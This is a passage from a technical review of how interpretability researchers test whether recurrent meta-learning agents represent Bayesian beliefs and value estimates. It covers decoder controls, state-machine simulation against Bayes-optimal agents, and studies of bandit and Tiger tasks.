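| Limited capacity | Use a linear decoder or a very small network | The decoder performs a complicated calculation itself |
| Held-out tasks | Fit the decoder on some payoff pairs and test it on others | The decoder relies on patterns peculiar to some tasks |

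*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) shows why one control cannot replace another. It studies a policy that builds molecules step by step and receives a reward for drug-likeness. Linear decoders recovered many chemical properties from the policy's activations, and fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. Their scores barely changed when the test molecules had core structures absent from the fitting data, and they beat a decoder that used standard chemical descriptors on six of eleven properties. These results did not show that the network had learned chemistry through training, because an untrained network with the same architecture, tested on a random split of the molecules, scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness, the decoder explained 58.6 percent of the variance with the trained network and 58.1 percent with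 the untrained one. Training had changed the policy, since only the trained version could build high-reward molecules, but these decoders could not detect the change.

A S and colleagues used only one untrained network, and random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, proposes a test against many. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

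$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Comparing a trained network with 20 random ones cannot give a p-value below 0.048. In the paper's test of the language model BERT, decoders for the sentiment of film reviews beat chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Comparing a trained network with its own starting weights shows what training added, while comparing it with a well-tuned reservoir shows whether a decoder needs learned dynamics at all.

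What the raw-history control shows depends on which quantity the decoder predicts. In a bandit, the number of wins on an arm is a sum over outcomes, so a linear decoder can read it perfectly from the history. Finding it in the hidden state shows only that the network has kept it. Computing the posterior mean requires dividing by the number of pulls on that arm, which varies from run to run. If a linear decoder can read the posterior mean from the hidden state but not from the raw history, that is better evidence that the network did part of the computation. The hidden state cannot contain more information about the belief than the full history does, but it can make that information easier to decode. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes measures of this kind, which quantify what a representation adds beyond a baseline for a specified family of decoders.

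Testing decoders on arbitrary targets is a method from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted decoders to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and fitted the decoders again. A decoder can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A linear decoder scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random labels. A decoder with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so it was only slightly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising.

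For a bandit agent, the equivalent is to give each sequence of pulls and outcomes its own random number. This check matters most for short bandits, because the same few sequences appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that such tasks are unlike the real one, since the best solution is pure memorisation. High selectivity also means less than some accounts suggest, because an untrained network can encode the property being decoded too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which may be true.

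Elapsed time needs a separate control. The belief about an arm becomes more precise as pulls accumulate, so a decoder could predict precision fairly well from elapsed time alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the property of interest was more common early in the model's written reasoning than late. One of its controls shuffles the correct labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main decoders still beat their shuffled counterparts. In a bandit, researchers could shuffle beliefs among runs at the same pull number.

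Limiting the decoder's capacity makes memorising harder. When Hewitt and Liang cut the decoder's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on random labels fell from 92.8 to 80.6 percent, while accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.3 to 97.2 percent. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during fitting, did not reliably help. But a strict limit can hide information that is present. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that recovering the structure of a sentence takes a quadratic decoder. A linear decoder also doesn't rule out the reservoir effect, as Hennig and colleagues show with random networks.

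Held-out tasks matter more for a meta-learner than for a network trained on one task. A decoder fit only on bandits with one good arm and one bad arm could estimate the left arm's payoff from the right arm's results. It would then pass a test on new runs of the same bandits but fail on bandits where both arms are good.

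## Comparing the network with a Bayes-optimal learner state by state

A network that only records its history can pass a decoding test, so researchers also use a stricter test called state-machine simulation. They give the same experience to the network and to a Bayes-optimal agent, which solves the task as well as possible, and check whether each one's memory can replace the other's. Mikulik and colleagues were the first to compare recurrent meta-learners with Bayes-optimal agents this way.

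### How the test works

A recurrent network with frozen weights is a state machine. At each step it takes its current state and the latest input, and produces an output and a new state. A Bayes-optimal agent for the two-armed bandit is also a state machine. Its state is the number of successes and failures on each arm. Each outcome increases one of these four counts by one, and the output is the best arm to pull next.

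Call the two machines $N$ and $M$. Machine $M$ simulates $N$ if some function $\phi$ translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ and meets two conditions:

- Transitions: if a series of inputs takes $N$ through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the same inputs take $M$ through $\phi(s_0), \phi(s_1), \ldots, \phi(s_T)$.
- Outputs: given the same input, $N$ in state $s$ and $M$ in state $\phi(s)$ produce the same output.

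If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent. Nobody can check these conditions for every possible input to a network with continuous activations, so Mikulik and colleagues measure how nearly they hold:

1. Feed the same inputs to both machines and record their states at every step. In a bandit, the inputs are the actions and rewards from one agent's recorded runs.
2. Fit $\phi$, a small neural network, to predict the state of $M$ from the state of $N$ at the same step.
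3. On held-out runs, measure the state dissimilarity, which is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$D_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \phi(s^N_t) - s^M_t \right\rVert^2$$

4. Put the translated state $\phi(s^N_t)$ into $M$, let $M$ produce an output from it, and compare this with the output of $N$. The difference is the output dissimilarity, $D_o$.
5. Swap the two machines and repeat.

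When $N$ is the network and $M$ is the Bayes-optimal agent, step 2 amounts to fitting a flexible decoder for the counts, so a low state dissimilarity in this direction adds little to a decoding result. The outputs and the reverse direction provide the new evidence.

A coin of unknown bias shows why the reverse direction matters. Suppose one run of tosses is heads, tails, heads and another is tails, heads, heads. A minimal Bayesian learner counts two heads and one tail in both runs, so it ends in the same state and gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the next toss. If the network ends in a different state after each run, $\phi$ can still translate from network to Bayes by mapping both network states to the same pair of counts. In the other direction, $\phi$ receives only those counts and must return a single network state, so it cannot be right for both runs.

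The one-unit random network from the previous section illustrates the size of the error. If 1 stands for heads, its state is 1.25 after heads, tails, heads; 1.5 after tails, heads, heads; and 0.75 after heads, heads, tails. If all three orders are equally common, the best single prediction of the state is their average, about 1.17, which matches none of them. The network has never been in that state, so its output from there may also be wrong.

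A memory is minimal if it merges every pair of histories with the same belief, and verbose if it keeps some of those histories distinct. Both kinds can be sufficient. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) demonstrates the difference on a small artificial process. A four-state summary and an eight-state summary both passed a check for missing predictive information, although the eight-state summary stored about 30 percent more information about the past.

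The reverse direction also limits what a powerful $\phi$ can achieve. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a related way of matching networks to algorithms. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, maps of unlimited complexity can align any network with any algorithm. One assumption is that the network keeps different inputs apart, as a verbose memory does. A flexible map from network to Bayes can therefore make a verbose network look Bayesian. A map from Bayes to network lacks this freedom because it can return only one network state for each Bayesian state.

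### Fourteen tasks with a known best solution

Mikulik and colleagues chose ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In the prediction tasks, the network predicts the next observation from a source with unknown parameters. Three of these tasks use coins, three use a variable with three possible values, and the other four use continuous quantities with exponential or normal distributions. In every case, a few numbers summarise the whole history. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean, these are the mean and precision of the belief, as in the snack-choice task.

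The bandits have two arms, with rewards that are either binary (0 or 1) or normally distributed, and the Bayes-optimal player uses Gittins indices. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on each task, starting from different random weights. The LSTMs had 32 units for prediction tasks and 256 for bandits.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. For prediction tasks, the comparison used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For bandit tasks, it used the difference in total reward, because two optimal players can choose different arms when the arms are equally good. The ten networks behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behaviour, as the theory of Ortega and colleagues predicts. Agents that saw only the last few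 steps did much worse, so the tasks require memory.

The comparison of states was less symmetrical. From network to Bayes, the state and output dissimilarities were both low, so the Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained network well. From Bayes to network, the state dissimilarity was low in almost all cases but the output dissimilarity often was not, so the network did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' memories are sufficient but not minimal, and that they might, for example, keep the coin sequences apart.

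Some of the output error could also come from their procedure erasing information that the network uses, whether or not that information is redundant in the Bayesian sense. Before fitting $\phi$, they reduced the network's 64 or 512 activations to as many principal components, the directions of greatest variation, as the Bayesian state has numbers. In trained networks, these two to four components held between 88 and 97 percent of the variance. The state dissimilarity could not reflect anything in the other components, and to get an output from a translated state, they set those components to their average values.

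Mikulik and colleagues fed trained and untrained networks the same histories, recorded from a trained agent. The untrained networks often had state dissimilarities as low as the trained ones, most clearly in the bandit tasks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the reservoir effect. A low state dissimilarity is therefore evidence of learning only if the outputs match too.

### Why redundant states survive training

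Networks merge some histories that call for the same behaviour, even though the training objective does not require a minimal memory. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how this happens in a network that reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd. A machine with two states can do this for strings of any length. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all strings of up to ten digits.

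The network first gave every string its own state, so its memory was a complete tree of possible histories. Once it fitted the training data, states began to merge, and it soon gave correct answers for strings far longer than any in training. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same output after every possible continuation. But many other pairs that could have merged did not, and the final machine had far more than two states.

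Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two histories require the same outputs and lie close together in activation space, training can quickly correct the output of one state by moving it towards the other. With small starting weights, each recurrent step shrinks the distance between histories, so long strings start closer together than short ones. Short strings therefore often stay separate. By this account, a network would often fail to merge sequences of three coin tosses.

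The amount of training may matter too. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) suggests that training past convergence keeps pulling equivalent states together. But the networks in that paper learned from correct answers, while a bandit agent learns from noisy rewards that depend on its own choices, so it could merge states more slowly or not at all.

A network can also keep too few distinctions. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to recognise strings that follow simple grammatical rules, then looked for a map from the network's states to those of the smallest machine that recognises the same strings. The map they found could identify a cluster of that machine's states but not the individual state within it. Such a mismatch would appear when mapping the network's states to those of the Bayes-optimal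 learner, a direction in which the trained agents of Mikulik and colleagues did well.

### An agent trained to predict as well as to act

Kuo and colleagues used state-machine simulation to test whether a different training objective would produce a more compact memory. They compared RL² with an agent that has almost the same architecture but learns its memory by prediction.

Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a bottleneck layer of between 4 and 16 units, from which a small network chooses actions. In RL², the outer loop trains all of this to increase reward. In the predictive agent, the bottleneck describes a probability distribution over a hidden variable $m_t$, by its mean and variance. Two further networks take a sample of $m_t$ and the agent's next action and predict the observation and reward that will follow. At each step, training increases

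$$\log p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) - 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\, q(m_t \mid \tau_t) \,\big\|\, q(m_{t-1} \mid \tau_{t-1}) \,\right]$$

where $q$ is the distribution that the bottleneck describes and $\tau_t$ is the history. The first two terms reward accurate predictions. The third penalises the agent for moving its distribution away from the previous one, so the distribution should change only when new evidence improves the predictions. The reward objective trains the small action network but sends no gradient back into the recurrent layer or the bottleneck. The policy still affects what the memory learns, because its actions determine which histories the agent experiences.

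Kuo and colleagues tested the agents on six classes of task. Three were bandit tasks, namely the ordinary two-armed bandit with 40 pulls, bandits whose arms switch between good and bad states, and the 11-armed "oracle" bandit described earlier, in which one arm's payout identifies the best arm. Two more were versions of the Tiger problem, a standard test of decisions under uncertainty. The agent faces two doors and gains 10 if it opens the one hiding a treasure, but loses 100 if it opens the one hiding a tiger. Listening reduces the reward by 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.8 or, in the harder version, 0.7. If $b$ is the agent's belief that a door is safe, opening it is worth $110b - 100$ on average, which is positive only if $b$ is above 0.91. Starting from $b = 0.5$, the agent needs two matching sounds to pass this threshold at an accuracy of 0.8 and three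 at 0.7. In the dynamic Tiger task, the tiger also has a 10 percent chance of changing sides at every step, so old sounds become less reliable. In the last class, a cart has to use noisy rewards to find a hidden goal at one end of a track.

Both agents came close to the best possible return on most of these tasks. The table shows the state dissimilarities for three of the tasks after training, multiplied by 100 and averaged over at least five training runs.

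| Task | Layer | Network to Bayes, RL² | Network to Bayes, predictive | Bayes to network, RL² | Bayes to network, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Recurrent | 1.19 | 0.71 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
| Two-armed bandit | Bottleneck | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | Recurrent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 29.50 | 14.39 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | Bottleneck | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
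| Oracle bandit | Recurrent | 0.51 | 0.14 | 53.72 | 39.33 |
| Oracle bandit | Bottleneck | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

On the first two tasks, both agents earned nearly the best possible return. The belief was easy to recover from RL²'s recurrent layer, but predicting the layer's state from the belief gave a large error, so the layer held much information besides the belief. RL² therefore played well without compressing its history. This fits Ni and colleagues' ranking of memories, in which an agent can learn to predict returns without keeping a full belief.

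In the reverse direction, from Bayes to network, the predictive agent's bottleneck matched the Bayesian state much more closely than RL²'s did. The bottleneck's small size cannot fully explain this, because RL²'s was the same size. From network to Bayes, the predictive agent had no general advantage, and on the dynamic Tiger task the belief was slightly easier to recover from RL².

The predictive agent's recurrent layer still held information beyond the Bayes-optimal learner's state. On the two-armed bandit, the error in mapping Bayes-optimal states to the layer's states was almost twice that of RL². The recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next, and the network computes the bottleneck afresh from it each time. So even this agent extracts its compact belief from a much less compact memory.

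Comparisons between layers in the reverse direction, from Bayes to network, need some caution. The error is in the units of the network's activations, so a layer with small activations would have a small error for that reason alone. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the components before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues do not mention doing so. Kuo and colleagues also do not describe first reducing the activations to a few components, which may be why they found large state dissimilarities in this direction where Mikulik and colleagues found small ones. The two studies also used different test runs. Kuo and colleagues took theirs from the Bayes-optimal agent, and Mikulik and colleagues took theirs from the trained network.

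Kuo and colleagues tested two variants of the predictive agent. In the first, the reward objective also trained the recurrent layer and bottleneck, which brought no consistent improvement. The bottleneck's error from Bayes to network fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on the two-armed bandit but rose from 1.78 to 2.03 on the dynamic Tiger task. A predictive objective can therefore produce a compact belief without any policy gradient reaching the encoder, the part of the network that turns history into the bottleneck. In the second variant, they removed the penalty on changes to the distribution, and the bottleneck's error from network to Bayes on the oracle bandit rose from 0.08 to 24.4. On that task, prediction produced a belief-like bottleneck only with the penalty.

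### Where RL² falls short

In the oracle bandit, the agent has six pulls. Without discounting, an agent that consults the oracle first and then collects 5 on each remaining pull earns 25.55 on average. One that ignores the oracle and tries the other arms in turn until it finds the winner earns 14.4.

The predictive agent learned the best policy. RL² learned to consult the oracle but often failed to pull the arm the oracle indicated. One likely reason is that reward alone rarely teaches RL² what the oracle's number means, since it learns this mainly by happening to pull the winning arm after consulting the oracle. The predictive agent has to predict the reward of whichever arm it pulls, which it can do reliably only if it has identified the winning arm.

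The RL² agent of Wang and colleagues solved a version in which the network had a separate input for each possible reward, so it did not have to convert a single number into one of ten arms. The agent in the later experiment therefore failed because it did not learn from reward how to use that number correctly. Its failure does not show that a recurrent agent cannot solve the problem. In the table, a flexible map recovered the correct belief from RL²'s recurrent layer with an average error of only 0.0051, though the error varied widely between runs. This suggests that the layer largely contained the information but the agent did not use it consistently.

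Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a more compact belief helps an agent in a new situation. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task with a listening accuracy of 0.7 and tested them, without further training, at an accuracy of 0.8. The predictive agent averaged a return of −15.94, compared with −25.56 for RL². Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the predictive agent's better representation.

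Some of the gap between the two agents may have carried over from training, though, because at an accuracy of 0.7 the predictive agent had come close to the best possible return and RL² had not. The predictive agent's score is also close to that of an agent that listens at every step and never opens a door. Such an agent would have a discounted return of −15.7 over 30 steps or −17.4 over 40 steps. Much of the predictive agent's lead could therefore come from avoiding the tiger.

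In a second experiment, both agents first trained on oracle bandits in which the winner was always one of arms 1 to 5, then moved to bandits in which it was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new version much faster. However, RL² also has difficulty learning this task from reward in the first place, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of a compact belief either.

### The need for a computable best solution

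State-machine simulation needs a Bayes-optimal agent to compare with, which means computing both the correct belief and the best action for each belief. The value of an action $a$ under the belief $b_t$ depends on every belief that could follow:

$$Q(a \mid b_t) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid a, b_t)\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid b_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

Here $b_{t+1}$ is the belief after action $a$ yields reward $r$. In a two-armed bandit with 20 pulls and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 8,855 possible sets of counts before a pull, and a computer can easily work backwards through all of them. With ten arms and 100 pulls, there are more than $10^{22}$. Gittins indices avoid this growth by scoring each arm from its own counts alone, but that only works if the arms are independent. Kuo and colleagues handled the Tiger tasks and switching bandits by dividing the range of possible beliefs into a grid,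 which is practical because those beliefs consist of one or two probabilities. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for two probabilities and $10^{20}$ for ten.

Neither computation is feasible for most tasks of practical interest, according to *VariBASed* (2026), which proposes a way to approximate both. Researchers therefore choose or design tasks for which both are feasible. Kuo and colleagues made their cart task by simplifying a standard one, in which a simulated robot has to work out which way to run, until they could compute the best policy. Evidence from such tasks may not carry over to harder ones, where training is also less likely to reach the best solution. RL² already fell short of the best solution on the two hardest tasks in Kuo and colleagues' set.

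Researchers can still run part of the test when they can compute the belief but not the best policy, because the state dissimilarity only uses states. Work on prediction has taken this approach furthest. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit letters as they move between a few hidden states. They knew each process, so they could calculate the exact belief about its hidden state after every letter. At the best layer, linear decoders explained between 83 and 99 percent of the variance in these beliefs. The networks are far larger than any bandit agent, but the processes are still small enough for exact calculation. The comparison also only predicts beliefs from activations, not activations from beliefs, so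 it cannot show how much other information the activations hold.

Mikulik and colleagues point out that neither machine in the comparison has to be Bayes-optimal. Researchers could compare two trained networks on a task that nobody can solve exactly. They would still need test runs that cover enough of what an agent might experience, which becomes harder as tasks grow. A close match would show that the two networks had learned equivalent procedures, but both could depart from the Bayesian solution in the same way.

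## Value estimates in the critic output and in the hidden state

An agent with a perfect belief about a bandit still has to use that belief to choose an action. The usual way is to estimate how much reward each action will bring and take the one with the highest estimate. Researchers have found signs of such estimates in recurrent meta-learners, but they use the word "value" for at least four different things.

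### Four meanings of value

The critic output $\hat V_t$ predicts the reward that the agent's own policy, mistakes included, will earn from the situation as a whole. It does not give a separate value for each arm. Wang and colleagues (2018) use this output to compute their simulated agents' reward prediction errors.

The policy layer does not use the critic's output, so discarding the value layer after training, as Alver and Precup do, leaves every action probability at test time unchanged. The hidden state may still contain value information, because the critic's training shaped any recurrent weights it shares with the policy.

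The expected payoff of an action is the average reward from taking it once, given the current belief. For a bandit arm, this is the posterior mean. The long-run value $Q(a \mid b_t)$, defined in the previous section, also includes the rewards from all later pulls, assuming the agent plays them as well as possible. It therefore accounts for the benefit of what the agent learns from the action.

"Value" can also mean a quantity that the policy uses, so that changing it would change the choice. A network could act on a rough score that differs from the critic output, the expected payoff and the long-run value, or it could encode accurate long-run values that never affect its actions. Researchers have to alter the activations to show that the policy depends on a quantity.

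### An example with two pulls left

Suppose an agent has two pulls left. The agent knows that one arm gives a reward with probability 0.5. It has never tried the other arm, whose reward probability has a uniform prior. Both arms have an expected reward of 0.5.

If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it wins half the time. A win raises that arm's posterior mean to 2/3, so the agent pulls it again. A loss lowers the mean to 1/3, so the agent switches to the known arm. If it starts with the known arm, it learns nothing, and the second pull is worth 0.5 whichever arm it chooses. The long-run values, without discounting, are

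$$Q(\text{unknown}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 1.083, \qquad Q(\text{known}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1.0$$

An accurate critic would output 1.083 if the policy always tried the unknown arm first, and 1.042 if the policy chose its first arm at random and then played well.

Over ordinary runs, expected payoff and long-run value rise and fall together, so a decoder fitted to either would probably predict the other quite well. Researchers therefore need to test the decoder in situations where the two differ. They can keep the belief fixed and change the number of pulls left. The unknown arm's lead in long-run value is 0.083 with two pulls left and zero with one, while the difference in expected payoff is zero both times. They can also raise the known arm's probability to 0.55. With two pulls left, expected payoff is then higher for the known arm (0.55 to 0.5),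 but long-run value is higher for the unknown arm (1.108 to 1.10). If the decoder's output follows long-run value in such cases, the decoder is not simply reading expected payoff.

The decoder should predict the difference between the arms' long-run totals rather than each total separately. The totals shrink as fewer pulls remain, so a decoder could predict them fairly well from the pull number alone. The difference still depends only on the four counts and the pull number, so the earlier controls, especially the raw-history comparison, apply here too.

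The unknown arm's lead also depends on the discount factor used in training. A discount factor of 0.75 on the second pull, the value Wang and colleagues used in their first simulation, reduces the lead from 0.083 to 0.063. Their volatility task used 0.1, which would reduce it to 0.008. An agent trained with a factor that low gains little from representing long-run value separately from expected payoff.

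Exploration does not show that an agent tracks long-run value either. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents meta-trained on a three-armed bandit continued to explore, with no appreciable loss of performance, when training gave them no credit for reward in later episodes.

### Units that vary with value

In their first simulation, Wang and colleagues looked for value in individual units. They copied a task in which monkeys chose between two targets for juice. Each arm has a baseline probability of reward, $p_0(a)$, and becomes more likely to pay the longer the agent leaves it alone:

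$$p(a) = 1 - \left[1 - p_0(a)\right]^{n(a)+1}$$

Here $n(a)$ counts the trials since the agent last chose arm $a$. The two baselines always add up to 0.5. If they are 0.4 and 0.1, the poorer arm's probability rises to 0.41 once $n$ reaches 4, just above the better arm's baseline. A good player therefore returns to the poorer arm occasionally.

Wang and colleagues trained their LSTM for about 15,000 episodes of 50 to 100 trials, then tested it on 500 more. The network divided its choices between the arms roughly in proportion to the rewards they yielded, as the monkeys did. It also did this for ranges of baselines that were not used in training.

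The researchers then related each unit's activity at the start of a trial to four factors: the previous action, the previous reward, the interaction of the two, and the current value of choosing left. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely activity follows one factor after accounting for the others. Each factor was correlated with the activity of some units, matching the kinds of signal another group had recorded in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The activity of almost all units also varied with the action the network was about to take, generally more strongly than with any of the four factors.

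The previous action and reward are inputs to the network at the same step, so units can reflect them without any memory. Value is more informative because it depends on events over many trials. But the values of the two arms had a correlation of −0.95, so Wang and colleagues analysed only the left one. This makes a unit that rises with the left arm's value almost impossible to distinguish from one that falls with the right arm's value or follows the difference between them. The upcoming action was not among the four factors, so some of the apparent value coding could be the network's preference for left. Training the critic could also have put value information in the shared hidden layer even if the policy did not need it.

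### Why value and choice are hard to separate

A trained policy carries information about value in its action probabilities. The training term that keeps the policy from becoming too certain is a bonus, equal to a weight $\beta$ multiplied by the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. For a single choice between actions with values $Q(a)$, the policy that maximises expected value plus this bonus satisfies

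$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})} = \frac{Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right})}{\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues make the same point when they compare the final weight on entropy to the temperature of a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. With $\beta = 0.05$, the default of Wang and colleagues, a policy that follows this softmax chooses the better of two actions about 84 percent of the time when their values differ by 0.083. To the extent that training reaches this solution, anyone who can decode the policy's preference can also decode the difference in value, even if the network never calculated the two values separately.

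Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, demonstrated the same problem in neuroscience. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, that track the value of one particular action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that has no action values at all. It keeps a single number $W$ and chooses action 1 with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-W})$. After each trial it changes $W$ by

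$$\Delta W = 0.17\,(2R - 1)(a - P)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if it chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. Starting from $W = 0$, a rewarded choice of action 1 raises $W$ to 0.085 and the probability of repeating it from 0.5 to 0.52.

They then simulated neurons whose firing depended only on $P$ and applied the standard analysis, which fits a value-learning model to the learner's choices, calculates the values the model implies, and tests each neuron's firing against those values. The analysis classified 38 percent of these neurons as coding for the value of a single action, compared with 9.5 percent expected by chance. The choice probability depends on both values, in opposite directions, but in noisy data often only one of the two correlations reaches statistical significance. The standard method then wrongly treats the other as absent.

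Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, unconnected with any task, and found that 42 percent passed as action-value neurons. Values change slowly during learning, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance, even in longer experiments. They propose comparing each neuron's correlation with the values from its own session against its correlations with values from other sessions. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 percent. A later reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, defends the existence of these signals but agrees that slow fluctuations make them hard to demonstrate rigorously.

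LSTM units are especially prone to this second problem because they keep their memory from one time step to the next by default. Researchers can adapt the remedy by pairing activations from one run with values from another.

Researchers can feed a network any history, so they can also separate value from choice when they design an experiment. Suppose one set of histories gives the arms expected payoffs of 0.5 (left) and 0.1 (right), and another gives 0.5 and 0.9. A signal for the left arm's value should be the same in both sets, while the preference reverses. If both arms go from 0.2 to 0.8, both values should rise while the preference hardly changes.

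A network could pass both tests without calculating a value for each arm. If its policy and critic share a hidden layer, that layer carries a preference between the arms for the policy and a predicted return for the critic. The preference follows the difference between the two arms' values, and the predicted return tends to rise with their sum. A linear decoder can therefore approximate one arm's value by adding the two signals, and the other's by subtracting the preference from the predicted return.

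### A separate network for value

Keeping the critic in a separate network from the one that chooses actions reduces this ambiguity. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained two recurrent networks, each with 100 units by default. The decision network receives the observations and chooses actions. The value network receives the decision network's activity and the chosen actions, and predicts future reward. Training uses this prediction as the baseline for updating the decision network, but minimising the prediction error changes only the value network's weights. Removing the value network after training leaves behaviour unchanged.

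Any value information in the decision network must therefore come from learning to act. Song and colleagues write that this information is "implicitly contained in the policy". In their simplest task, the network receives noisy evidence for left or right and earns a reward of 1 for reporting the stronger side. Units in the decision network become more active as evidence for one side builds up and less active as evidence for the other does. The expected reward is high when the evidence is strong in either direction, so the value network has to calculate something like the absolute value of the evidence. A linear decoder might fail to read the expected reward from a decision unit, even though the unit's activity determines it.

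In another task, the decision network could decline to judge on half of the trials and take a guaranteed reward worth 0.7 times the reward for a correct answer. The best policy is to take this offer whenever the probability of being right is below 0.7. The trained networks took it more often when the evidence was weak or brief, and when they turned it down, they were right more often than on trials without the offer. The decision network must therefore encode some measure of confidence and use it to choose, without input from the value network. In this task, confidence is closely tied to expected reward.

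Song and colleagues also trained networks to choose between different amounts of two juices. In the value network, roughly 60 percent of active units followed the value of one of the offers, 20 percent followed the value of the chosen offer, and 20 percent followed the choice alone. Researchers had found similar types of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. The value network plays no part in choosing, so finding such units in a meta-learner would not show that its policy uses them. The decision network's units also responded to various task variables.

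The policy and the critic need different information. If the agent knows that one arm has an expected reward of 0.75 and the other 0.25, the value of the situation is the same whichever arm is better, but choosing the better arm requires knowing which it is. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more general account of this conflict, including an example in which the best representation for a critic does not contain enough information to choose the best action. In a shared network, the hidden state's contents also depend on the balance between the two training objectives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, warns that if the critic's objective dominates, the shared representation may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. Decoding value from a shared hidden state may therefore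 reveal more about the critic's training than about how the policy works.

Song and colleagues trained each network on a single fixed task, so the networks were not meta-learners. In the juice task, the relative value of the two juices never changed, so training could store it in the weights, whereas training cannot store the arm values of a new bandit.

### Value in drifting bandits

Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, compared 24 designs for meta-learning networks, some trained with a critic and some without. The task was a restless bandit with four arms, whose payoffs drifted over 300 pulls. The best design was an LSTM with a critic and noise added to its hidden activity. Thirty trained copies of it did about as well as 31 human players on the same task.

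The researchers fitted a direction in the hidden state, which they call the value axis, to predict the critic output. Position on this axis correlated at 0.97 with the reward from the previous pull and at −0.80 with a second fitted direction, which predicts whether the network is about to switch arms. The hidden states leading to different choices formed separate clusters when estimated value was high and overlapped when it was low, which is when most switches happened. A decoder predicted the network's next arm 99.6 percent of the time when the network was about to stay and 70.2 percent when it was about to switch, compared with 25 percent by chance.

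The correlation of 0.97 does not show whether the value axis encodes a value estimate or only the last reward, which the network receives as an input, because a good value estimate would correlate about as strongly with that reward in this task. The best-fitting model of the networks' choices included a Kalman filter, which combines each new reward with earlier ones, weighting them by uncertainty. With the drift and noise that Tuzsus and colleagues specify, an ideal Kalman filter would give the newest reward a weight of only about 0.38 if the network kept pulling the same arm. The filter's estimates would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with that reward, because the payoffs drift over a much wider range than the noise in a single pull. A better test would be whether the value axis still reflects earlier rewards from the same arm after accounting for the latest one.

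The networks showed no sign of valuing an arm more for the information it could provide. In the model fitted to their choices, uncertainty about an arm made them slightly less likely to choose it, but made human players more likely to. The networks switched arms on only 14.5 percent of trials, compared with 31.5 percent for humans. Tuzsus and colleagues describe the networks' strategy as a mixture of repeating past choices and switching after poor rewards. This fits a network that follows recent payoffs better than one that estimates the long-run value of trying each arm. However, the model describes only behaviour, and the researchers did not try to decode long-run values from the hidden state.

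### More recent decoding, and agents without a critic

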